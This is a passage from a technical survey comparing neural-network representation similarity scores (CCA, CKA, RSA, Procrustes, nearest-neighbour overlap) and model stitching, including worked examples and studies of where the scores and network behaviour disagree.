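| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9% | 76–90% |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1% | 85–91% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87–96% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 37–84% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 74–96% |
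| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 of median distance | 80.6% | 71–77% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 | 99.1% | 89–98% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 | 99.3% | 81–96% |

On the convolutional networks, plain CCA did far worse than guessing, probably because it favours the widest layers. A layer with more units spans a larger space and so correlates better with any other layer. Normalisation also matters, since the numerator of linear CKA alone identified only 22.2% of the layers.

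CKA's large lead on convolutional networks doesn't carry over to Transformers, where every score did better than chance and PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. The Transformer comparisons used 75,804 tokens, many times the number of units in a layer, and every sublayer had the same width. These two conditions remove the problems that hurt CCA on the convolutional networks.

The test also assumes that corresponding layers are the most similar. That is plausible for networks with the same architecture, but a score can pass by measuring something that depends on depth and has little to do with what the network computes. Passing doesn't show how well a score tracks a network's behavior.

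### Labels, width and data

CCA and CKA agree on some findings about convergence. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks on CIFAR-10, some with the true labels and some with shuffled labels that the networks could only memorise. Early layers were about equally similar across all the networks. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were more similar to one another than the memorising networks were, though still clearly different. The memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on true labels.

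They also found that wider networks learned more similar representations. They compared a random subset of 128 filters from each final layer so that width itself would not distort the score. PWCCA distance correlated with test accuracy at −0.96, but width also varied, so this does not establish that convergence makes networks accurate. Kornblith and colleagues also found greater similarity in wider networks using CKA, which approached 1 as layers widened, first in the early layers. Both scores compare groups of units rather than single units, so this is compatible with the falling share of matched neurons that Dravid and colleagues found.

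Even networks trained on different datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, had similar representations in their early layers according to CKA. These representations were much less similar to those of untrained networks. Networks trained from different seeds were similar mainly along a few high-variance directions. In the last layer before the output, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, which is the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

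### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists had been comparing tables of inputs since before CKA. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), a table of distances between response patterns describes which distinctions a brain region or model emphasises. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, list its uses, which include comparisons between individuals, between species, and between brain activity and behavior. The steps are:

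1. Choose a measure of dissimilarity, and compute it for every pair of inputs in each system.
2. List the entries on one side of each table's diagonal, since the other side repeats them.
3. Correlate the two lists.

RSA = corr(v(D_X), v(D_Y)), where D_X and D_Y are tables of dissimilarities between activation patterns and v lists the entries in half of a table. Klabunde and colleagues describe RSA as a framework that leaves open how to measure dissimilarity and how to compare the two lists. The original version used 1 minus the Pearson correlation to measure dissimilarity and Spearman's rank correlation to compare the lists.

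These choices determine which transformations leave the score unchanged. With ordinary (Euclidean) distances, rotations, shifts and uniform scaling have no effect. The distances for X and Z rank the pairs differently but agree on which are farthest apart. Spearman's correlation between the two lists is 0.5 and Pearson's is −0.32, so the choice of correlation in the last step can change even the sign of the score.

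Correlation distance also makes RSA sensitive to rotations. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses Pearson correlation in both steps and describes RSA as invariant to rotations, but the rotated copy R is a counterexample. With two units, the correlation between two inputs' patterns is 1 if the same unit is more active for both, and −1 otherwise. The first unit is more active for inputs 1 and 2 in X, but for inputs 2 and 4 in R. The RSA score for X and R is therefore −0.5, the same as for X and Z. This happens because correlation subtracts the average over units from each input's pattern, and that average depends on the choice of axes. Two units are an extreme case, but the invariance is not exact in a wide layer either.

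### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

In Greek myth, Procrustes stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis is milder, since it only turns or reflects one representation to bring it as close as possible to the other:

d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖_F over all Q with QᵀQ = I.

The minimum is exactly √(‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖₍*₎), where the nuclear norm ‖·‖₍*₎ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) points out that this formula also works for layers of different widths.

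For X and Z the best rotation is none at all. The second unit differs by 9 on each of the four inputs, so the distance is √(4 × 81) = 18. This number depends on the overall scale of the activations. *Geometric Stability* (2026) uses a version that does not:

1. Subtract each unit's mean.
2. Divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm.
3. Find the best rotation from the singular value decomposition of the product of the two matrices.
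4. Subtract the remaining squared distance, divided by the sum of the two matrices' squared norms, from 1.

The result simplifies to ‖XᵀY‖₍*₎ / (‖X‖_F ‖Y‖_F). For X and Z this is 56 / (√20 × √416), or about 0.61, and for X and R it is 1.

X and Z also show how the normalised Procrustes similarity relates to CKA and CCA. They vary along the same two directions and differ only in how much, with singular values of (4, 2) for X and (4, 20) for Z. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) gives the formulas for such cases. The normalised Procrustes similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of singular values. CKA is the cosine between their squares, (16, 4) and (16, 400). CCA replaces every singular value with 1, so the lists become identical. X and Z therefore appear less alike under scores that magnify differences in variance more.

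The Procrustes distance is a metric, unlike CCA and CKA scores. It therefore obeys the triangle inequality, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. This makes it suitable for clustering many networks or arranging them on a map. The angle whose cosine is the normalised similarity, about 52 degrees for X and Z, is also a metric.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) extends the idea to a family of metrics. A researcher chooses which alignments to allow and measures the distance left after the best one. Allowing only permutations compares the layers unit by unit. Whitening both layers first makes the metric invariant to all invertible linear maps, as CCA is. Partial whitening gives values in between. For example, averaging each layer with its whitened version raises the cosine for X and Z from 0.61 to 0.70.

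### Mutual nearest neighbours

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses only the closest pairs of inputs:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k,

where N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in X, not counting i itself. To compute it, find each input's k nearest neighbours in both representations, count how many appear in both sets, divide by k, and average over the inputs.

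In X, the nearest neighbour of (2, 1) is the second input, at a distance of 2. In Z, the second input is 20 away and the third is 4 away, so the third becomes the nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour changes for all the other inputs too, so mKNN with k = 1 is 0. With k = 2 it is 1, because in both representations each input's two nearest neighbours are the two inputs that are not diagonally opposite it. As *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes, the score must approach 1 as k approaches the size of the test set. A value of mKNN is therefore hard to interpret without k and the number of inputs, which also determine the overlap expected by chance.

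Rotations, shifts and uniform scaling do not affect mKNN with Euclidean distances. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains, the score is also unaffected by any other change, even a nonlinear one, that preserves each input's set of neighbours. But a small change can matter if it alters the order of distances. For example, mKNN with k = 1 is still 1 when the second unit of X is stretched by a factor of 1.9, but it is 0 at a factor of 2.1. Between those two factors, linear CKA falls only from 0.88 to 0.83. In practice, averaging over many inputs smooths out such jumps.

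Some papers divide the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs in the two sets combined, instead of by k, which gives the Jaccard similarity. If two sets of ten neighbours have five members in common, mKNN is 0.5 and the Jaccard similarity is 0.33, so the two scores are not interchangeable.

Huh and colleagues adopted mKNN after CKA showed only a very weak trend toward alignment between models. They considered CKA too strict for their purpose because it also compares exact similarities between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They also defined an intermediate score, CKNNA, which applies the CKA formula only to pairs that are neighbours in both representations. Enlarging the neighbourhood to the whole test set turns CKNNA into ordinary CKA, and treating all neighbouring pairs as equally similar turns it into mKNN.

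### Which question each score suits

| Score | Changes that leave it unaffected | X and Z | X and rotated copy R |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map, shifts | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA (99%) | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA | Uniform scaling, shifts | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | 0.28 | 1 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance and rank correlation | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | 0.5 | 1 |
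| Procrustes similarity, normalised | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | 0.61 | 1 |
| mKNN, k = 1 | Anything that preserves neighbour sets | 0 | 1 |

Every entry in the X and Z column is correct. The two layers contain the same linearly readable information, but their dominant directions differ, and each input has a different nearest neighbour in X than in Z. A claim that two networks have converged therefore needs to specify which of these properties they share.

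CCA is suited to testing whether unrestricted linear readouts could extract the same information from two layers, but it needs many more inputs than units. SVCCA and PWCCA are suited to testing the narrower question of whether the layers' prominent directions carry the same information, but SVCCA requires a threshold and PWCCA is asymmetric. Linear CKA is the natural first choice for finding which layers of two networks correspond, or whether their most active directions agree, though a few extreme inputs can dominate the score.

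Procrustes distance is the better choice when the whole geometry matters or when arranging many networks by similarity. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, with suitable normalisation, the Procrustes distance between two representations also limits how much linear decoders trained on them differ on average. This is a stronger kind of agreement than the kind CCA measures, because a practical decoder has limited data and a penalty on large weights, which make faint directions harder to use than strong ones.

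RSA suits comparisons where the measuring instrument or human judgments determine the appropriate distance, as they often do with brain recordings. mKNN is the most direct measure of whether two networks group the same inputs together, regardless of how they arrange the groups. It can compare a vision model with a language model, given pairs such as images and their captions, but two models with a high score may still disagree about any pair of inputs that are not close neighbours.

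## How similarity scores and network behaviour come apart

A similarity score compares how layers arrange their inputs, but a network's behavior also depends on what later layers do with that arrangement. Two networks can therefore behave differently despite a high score, or alike despite a low one. Researchers have produced both mismatches on purpose, and both also occur in unaltered networks.

### How one input can produce a high score

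Take two layers of one unit each. On 999 inputs their activations are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then add one more input, for which both units have an activation of 100. Each unit's mean over the 1,000 inputs is now 0.1, and, ignoring sampling error, the correlation between the units is

r = (100² − 1,000 × 0.1²) / (999 + 100² − 1,000 × 0.1²) = 9,990 / 10,989 ≈ 0.91.

Linear CKA between single units is their squared correlation, which is about 0.83 here and 0 without the extra input. If later layers classify inputs by the sign of the activation, the two networks agree on only about half of the other 999 inputs.

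The size of the effect depends on how large the outlier's square is relative to the sum of the other squares. With an activation of 10 instead of 100, CKA would be about 0.008.

CCA and normalised Procrustes similarity don't help here because, for single units, both equal the unsquared correlation, 0.91. RSA with ordinary distances and rank correlation gives only about 0.006, because the extra input appears in 999 of the 499,500 pairs. mKNN with a small k stays near chance for a similar reason.

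### Dominant images in large classifiers

Ordinary training can produce such outliers. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) studied a pattern that appears when linear CKA compares every pair of layers within one network. In networks that are large relative to their training set, long runs of consecutive layers score close to 1 with one another, forming a bright block on a heatmap.

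Inside a block, most of a layer's variance lies along a single direction, its first principal component. CKA weights agreement between directions by their variance, so the score for two such layers is roughly the squared cosine between their first components, and the other directions barely affect it.

Nguyen and colleagues projected each test image onto this component. Most of the values were small, but a few were orders of magnitude above the median. The images with these dominant values had blue backgrounds for one 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and white backgrounds for a second network with the same architecture but a different seed. Plain blue images activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did, and plain white images did the same in the second.

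When the researchers left out the most dominant 10% of images, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

Because the dominant images differ between seeds, layers inside the blocks of two separately trained networks look very different. Here, CKA makes the layers within a network look more alike than they are on most images, and a comparison between networks largely reflects which background color each one happens to respond to. Nguyen and colleagues suppressed the dominant component during training without harming performance on new images, so the networks don't need it to classify well.

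### Changing the score without changing the behavior

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far CKA can fall when some of the inputs shift together. Start with a centered activation matrix and an identical copy. In the copy, leave a fraction ρ of the inputs (call this set S) where they are, and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

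ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √D,

where x runs over the original representations of all the inputs. D is the effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², and the λ's are the variances along the principal components. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the move, its outputs stay exactly the same.

The formula also applies to a single outlier, because moving one input is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way. If two sets of representations differ in only one of 10,000 inputs, the effective dimensionality is 25 and that input is of typical size, the limit is 5/9,999, or about 0.0005.

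Davari and colleagues took a small CIFAR-10 classifier's last-hidden-layer representations of 10,000 images and moved some of them away from the rest, without crossing the boundaries between classes. A single linear classifier could still label both the original and altered representations with over 90% accuracy, but the CKA similarity score between them fell quickly toward 0. Moving just one image's representation also lowered the score drastically, but only when it was moved much farther.

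They then retrained the classifier to produce a chosen table of CKA scores between its own layers. The loss had one term for matching the original network's outputs and another for matching that table.

| Target for linear CKA | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% |

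Training toward other targets made the heatmap of scores look like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracy of at least 85.3%. Nobody specified how the network should change its scores, but in the version where all layers scored as similar, training had pushed part of one class far from everything else, which is the kind of shift the theorem describes.

Random activity that later layers ignore can also lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding a large amount of such noise to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers CKA to the order of √(k/P) or less, where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation and P is the number of inputs. For 5 dimensions and 2,000 inputs, √(k/P) is 0.05.

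*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) shows both kinds of error on one image classifier. The method changes the weights in small steps that keep the outputs nearly constant on 512 images, and here it steered toward a low CKA with the original network. CKA fell below the reference value for an untrained network, while accuracy dropped by less than 1%. Random weight changes that reduced accuracy by the same amount left CKA above 0.98. Even random changes that reduced accuracy to chance left CKA well above the steered network's score.

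These experiments show that someone can deliberately make similarity scores and network behaviour diverge. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter some of the problematic changes, and that the risk is greatest when a model's history is unknown, as with many models downloaded from public collections.

### Simple features take up more variance

Similarity scores that depend on variance can be misleading because important features don't always have more variance than unimportant ones. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features of the same inputs. Simple features accounted for more variance than complex ones, even when the networks had learned both equally well.

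This bias can push CKA in either direction. Suppose a layer encodes a simple feature and a complex one along perpendicular directions, with 90% of the variance on the simple feature. A second network encodes the same simple feature together with an unrelated complex one, in the same proportions. Linear CKA is

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99,

although the networks share only one of their two features. Now suppose that the second network encodes both of the first network's features, but with 90% of the variance on the complex one. The score is

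2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.22,

although the networks have exactly the same features.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can be arbitrarily close to 0 in the second kind of error. It constructs pairs of layers that produce identical outputs in the next layer but have a CKA of 2M/(M² + 1), which shrinks as M grows (M = 9 gives the 0.22 above). It also defines a version of CKA that first puts both layers into a standard form, which removes differences in the scale of individual features. Under the theory's assumptions, this version equals 1 whenever an invertible linear map links the two layers.

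### When the task does determine the representation

If so many representations can serve the same function, it's puzzling that networks with different seeds ever have similar ones. Braun and colleagues found that the task barely constrains the hidden layer of a two-layer linear network, and they also asked which further requirements would determine a unique hidden representation. The network's output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ contains the input weights and W₂ the readout weights.

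| Optimal solutions | Further requirement | Gram matrix of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Smallest ‖W₂W₁‖ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Smallest ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique for a given training set |
| Minimum weight norm | Smallest ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique for a given training set |

Here X is the matrix of training inputs. The last two types have different Gram matrices unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. So two networks can compute the same function and still get an imperfect similarity score, even when the training data completely determine each network's representation.

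Random noise in the weights favors the third type. For example, suppose a network with one hidden unit has to return its input unchanged, so that w₂w₁ = 1. Setting w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 works as well as setting both to 1. Adding independent noise with a small variance σ² to each weight gives the product a variance of about (w₁² + w₂²)σ², which is 2σ² for the balanced weights and 100σ² for the unbalanced ones. In a wider layer, the same preference for small activations and small readout weights determines the whole Gram matrix.

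Noise in the inputs favors the least-squares solutions, but their hidden layers are still almost arbitrary. Good performance on new data doesn't narrow down the representation either.

Braun and colleagues moved pairs of networks at random among the optimal solutions of one type. RSA scores stayed constant for the minimum-norm types. For least-squares solutions, they fluctuated unpredictably whether or not the two networks computed the same function. How well a linear map could predict one hidden layer from another depended more on the types of solution than on whether the functions matched.

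The same freedom exists in networks with ReLU units. The researchers took a trained digit classifier with 1,024 hidden units and rearranged its representations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted class in the training set. In other networks, they rescaled units, duplicated them or added units with no outgoing weights. These edits left the outputs unchanged but made the networks more vulnerable to noise in the weights.

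Ordinary training may well favour minimum-norm solutions, since researchers often penalise large weights and gradient descent is thought to tend toward these solutions even without that penalty. Similar representations would then reflect how people train networks as well as what the task requires.

### Testing the scores against behavior

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt require a similarity score to respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) but not to other changes (specificity). They began with BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018.

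The specificity test compared five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their seed. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own model. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer together than layers 7 and 4, or layers 7 and 10, of the same model.

The sensitivity test deleted principal components from the last layer, smallest first, until the similarity score showed a bigger difference from the original layer than it does between two networks trained from different random seeds. It also measured how accurately a linear classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews using the remaining components. Accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and guessing would give 50%.

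| Score | Share of components deleted at detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA is slow to detect the deletion because the deleted components have little variance, even though the classifier relied on them. PWCCA detects it sooner, but also gives a large difference between networks that differ only in their random seed.

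Ding and colleagues then measured how well each score's distances ranked differences in performance, over 30,480 comparisons. Averaged over the language tasks, the rank correlations were close: 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. They varied much more between tasks than between scores. When the representations came from different layers, the correlations with classifier accuracy were 0.76 to 0.91. For models trained from scratch with different seeds, the correlations with accuracy on a stress test involving numbers were 0.03 to 0.12. For image classifiers tested on corrupted photographs, they were no higher than 0.06.

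One of the tasks changed their view of specificity, the idea that a similarity score should ignore differences caused only by the random seed. It used 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had trained further on the same data with different seeds. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60% on pairs where a word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. Similarity scores computed only on the ordinary sentences still correlated with these differences, at 0.46 to 0.57. A score that ignored seeds entirely would therefore miss real differences in how the copies behave.

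Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, ran a larger benchmark with 24 scores, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests use behavior as the standard. For networks that differ only in their seed, a score should track differences in accuracy and differences in individual predictions. The other four use differences that the researchers built in:

- whether the networks trained on true or randomised labels;
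- how reliably an artificial shortcut in the training data gave away the label;
- how heavily the researchers altered the training inputs to make the networks more robust;
- how far apart two layers of one network are.

The table shows some results for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet18, an image classifier, on 100 ImageNet classes. The columns for predictions and layer distance give rank correlations. The shortcut column shows how well the score separates the groups of networks, where 1 is perfect separation.

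| Score | Predictions (BERT / ResNet18) | Shortcuts (BERT / ResNet18) | Layer distance (BERT / ResNet18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.11 |
| SVCCA | 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.20 |
| CKA | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.87 |
| Procrustes | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| RSA | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| Jaccard similarity of neighbours | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

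No similarity score consistently performed best. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and 11th for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers had used for images, ranked first for vision. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which tested new scores on the same benchmark, also describes performance as very task-dependent.

The column for predictions matters most for inferring behavior, and its values are low. The best of the 24 scores reached only 0.56 for BERT and 0.45 for ResNet18. A score's failure on the tests with built-in differences is less conclusive, because Klabunde and colleagues could not fully control what the networks learned from each kind of training.

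### Language models with similar representations and different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for the same gap in 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They asked the models 800 questions on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, recorded the activations at the last token of each question, and sorted the questions by how many of 14 core models got them right.

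Across the 91 pairs of core models, mean CKA was higher on questions that at most four models solved (0.897) than on questions that ten or more solved (0.830). Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on the first group (0.645) than on the second (0.584). Pairs of models that gave different answers had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). If the models had similar representations because they had all learned an accurate picture of the world, the results should show the opposite.

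The pattern does not hold for every subject. The gap between hard and easy questions was 0.110 in science, 0.084 for common misconceptions and only 0.007 for everyday situations. In mathematics the gap was reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard questions and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, but say this explanation still needs independent testing.

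Usama and Chang also trained a linear classifier to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions it relied on changed only 5.5% of answers on questions that most of the models had solved. Usama and Chang infer that the models share information about correctness but barely use it. The classifier may simply detect hard questions. That would explain why it works at all on other models, since many models fail on the same questions, and why the deletion changed few answers, since a model can't get the answer from information about difficulty alone.

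The paper's most quoted contrast, a CKA of 0.875 in the layers before correctness became readable and 0.274 in the layers after, may be its weakest. Usama and Chang interpret the drop as similar reading followed by different reasoning. But another of their comparisons gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the low figure probably depends on how they divided and paired the layers.

Untrained models complicate all of these comparisons, because their CKA with one another was 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models in the same test. Much of the similarity must come from the architecture and the inputs, so a difference of 0.07 between two sets of questions is hard to interpret without a baseline for each set. The study gives good reason to doubt that a high CKA between two language models means they will answer alike, but its evidence about how they reason is indirect.

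### Using scores alongside functional tests

Similarity scores are still useful for showing where two networks or layers differ, and a separate test can then establish whether the difference matters. A heatmap of CKA scores led Nguyen and colleagues to the dominant images. They then removed those images and suppressed the component, which showed what the block consisted of and that the networks could work without it. Kornblith and colleagues used similar heatmaps to detect when extra layers had stopped being useful.

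Comparing networks' behavior directly, without similarity scores, covers only the cases someone thought to test. In the experiment with 100 copies of BERT, the models looked interchangeable on ordinary sentences, but their representations of those sentences gave some indication that they would differ on other inputs. Ding and colleagues defend similarity scores because a handful of tests may miss differences that a comparison of the whole representation picks up.

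Davari and colleagues recommend using several scores and stating which kind of similarity each one measures. This guards against the quirks of any single score, but several scores can fail in the same way, as CKA, CCA and Procrustes do with the outlier at the start of this section. Plotting the activations, or recomputing the scores without the most extreme inputs, would expose that problem.

The right functional test depends on the claim. If two networks behave alike, their outputs should agree on each input, including unusual ones. If they hold the same information, readouts trained on each should perform equally well. The direct test of whether one layer could replace another is to make the replacement and measure the accuracy.

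A CKA of 1 between two layers doesn't guarantee that one can directly replace the other. In the four-input example from the previous section, the layer X and its rotated copy R have a CKA of 1, but a readout that classifies inputs by the sign of X's second unit gets two of the four wrong when it receives R instead. A small map between the layers that undoes the rotation fixes this. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) also reports the opposite case, in which a map between two trained networks preserves performance while CKA drops significantly. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that CKA values have no intuitive meaning on their own, whereas replacing a layer gives an accuracy to compare with the original network's.

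## Joining parts of different networks and translating between them

Model stitching joins the early layers of one trained network, f, to the late layers of another, g:

1. Cut f after layer i and g after layer j, and freeze the weights of both.
2. Put a small map s between the early part of f and the late part of g. It is usually affine, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant: s(h) = Ah + b.
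3. Train only s, using g's task.
4. Measure the accuracy of the combined network, g_late(s(f_early(x))), and subtract it from the accuracy of g. The difference is the stitching penalty.

A penalty near zero means that a simple map can extract what the late layers of g need from the early layers of f.

The two XOR networks from the first section have a penalty of zero in both directions, even though only the difference network separates (0, 1) from (1, 0). When the difference network's hidden units feed into the sum network's readout, h₁ − 2h₂, the map s can turn (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ + h₂, 0), which makes the output correct on all four inputs. In the other direction, s can turn (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ − 2h₂, 0). In both cases, s computes the answer for the readout to pass on, instead of turning one network's representation into the other's.

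The same shortcut exists at the last hidden layer of any network with a linear readout, because training s there amounts to training a new readout on f. At earlier layers, the answer usually can't be read out linearly yet, so the late layers of g are still needed to compute it.

### The first stitched networks

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers, which connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. Lenc and Vedaldi kept the late layers of AlexNet and took the early layers from three networks of similar design, one trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of photographs of scenes), and one on a mixture of the two. Each stitching layer was a bank of linear filters trained on ImageNet. AlexNet alone has a top-1 error of 43%.

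| Cut after | Early layers from ImageNet | From the mixture | From Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| conv2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| conv3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| conv4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| conv5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Joining the networks without a map gave an error above 99%, as expected from permutation symmetry. Once a map was added, the first two layers were nearly interchangeable regardless of the training data, but conv5 was much more specific to the task.

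A penalty of 3 points at conv4 is surprisingly small, given that the linear maps Li and colleagues fitted between AlexNets predicted conv4 units poorly. One likely reason is that a stitching map only has to preserve what later layers use, not every unit's exact activation. Lenc and Vedaldi saw this difference when they fitted maps to undo a vertical flip of the image. From conv3 onward, maps trained to reconstruct the original activations did so more accurately than maps trained on the classification loss, but led to far more classification errors.

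Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching to test whether successful networks all learn roughly the same internals. They trained pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers from different seeds, in several architectures, and stitched each pair at layers from input to output. For convolutional networks, they joined the two parts with a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the units at each image position but cannot move information between positions. Stitching reduced accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. Results were similar for pairs trained on separate sets of images. Bansal and colleagues conjecture that almost any two networks from the same training procedure can be stitched at every layer, a property they call stitching connectivity.

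Bansal and colleagues also joined early layers trained on ImageNet without labels to a network trained with labels, with a penalty of up to 5 points. In a smaller CIFAR-10 experiment, the penalty never exceeded 3 points, although CKA between the same networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. The researchers attribute the low CKA values to directions that don't matter for classification, which a stitching map can discard.

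Stitching can also show which of two layers is better, whereas CKA can show only that they differ. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. Early layers from a wide network also improved a narrow one, but the narrow network's early layers did not improve the wide one.

### How much of the agreement comes from the map

If the map s is flexible enough, it can learn the task itself. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by using an untrained network as f. The penalty was high at late layers but low at the first few. A low penalty at an early layer is weak evidence of shared learning, since random filters do almost as well there. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes using the same comparison to measure unwanted learning by the map.

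Stitching tests depend heavily on limiting what can be trained. When Bansal and colleagues retrained all the late layers instead of a small map, the test could fail to distinguish trained early layers from random ones. But enlarging the stitching filters from 1×1 to 9×9 barely changed the error for two trained networks, so their low penalties don't seem to depend on the exact size of the map.

They also varied the labels used to train f. The early halves of networks trained only to tell animals from objects were about as good as those of a normally trained network, but the early half of a network trained on entirely random labels was worse. All of these networks were trained on the same images, so the compatibility of the others depended on learning something from the labels.

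In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched small ResNets so that a late layer of f fed into a much earlier layer of g, and accuracy could still be high. They suspect that the map produces a representation that differs from the one g normally receives at that point but happens to give similar outputs. If so, a low penalty between corresponding layers is also weaker evidence that their representations are similar.

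One remedy is to fit s to g's own activations instead of to the correct labels. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends this as a compromise between comparing geometry and comparing function. For a linear map this is a least-squares problem, as Klabunde and colleagues note, so it also avoids the randomness of training. In the XOR example, the best affine map from the difference network explains none of the variance in the sum network's first hidden unit and a third in its second. The outputs are still correct, so the mismatch shows in the poor reconstruction and not in the accuracy.

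Even a perfect reconstruction would not show how f uses the information. For example, if the difference network's readout is changed to h₁ − h₂, it no longer computes XOR, but it still stitches into the sum network with no penalty. The stitched network depends on h₁ + h₂, which f's own readout does not use. Determining what f relies on requires an experiment on f itself, such as deleting a direction and checking whether its outputs change.

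### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, removed the trained map altogether. They choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by its cosine similarity to each of them:

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), cos(e(x), e(a₂)), …),

where e(x) is the network's representation of x and the a's are the anchors. The list has one entry per anchor, so networks of different widths produce lists of the same length.

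In the four-input layer X from the section on similarity scores, with the first two inputs as anchors, the relative representation of the first input is (1, 0.6) and that of the third is (−0.6, −1). The rotated copy R gives the same numbers because rotation preserves angles. In Z, where the second unit is ten times larger, the first input becomes (1, −0.92). Relative representations therefore make two networks compatible only if their original representations differ by little more than rotation, reflection and overall scale. Moschella and colleagues assume that this roughly holds for networks trained on similar data.

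The first test used two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different text. Before conversion, the two vectors for a word had an average cosine similarity of about 0.01. After conversion with 300 anchors, the average rose to 0.86. Only 34% to 39% of each word's neighborhood matched, measured by Jaccard similarity, so the agreement was far from complete.

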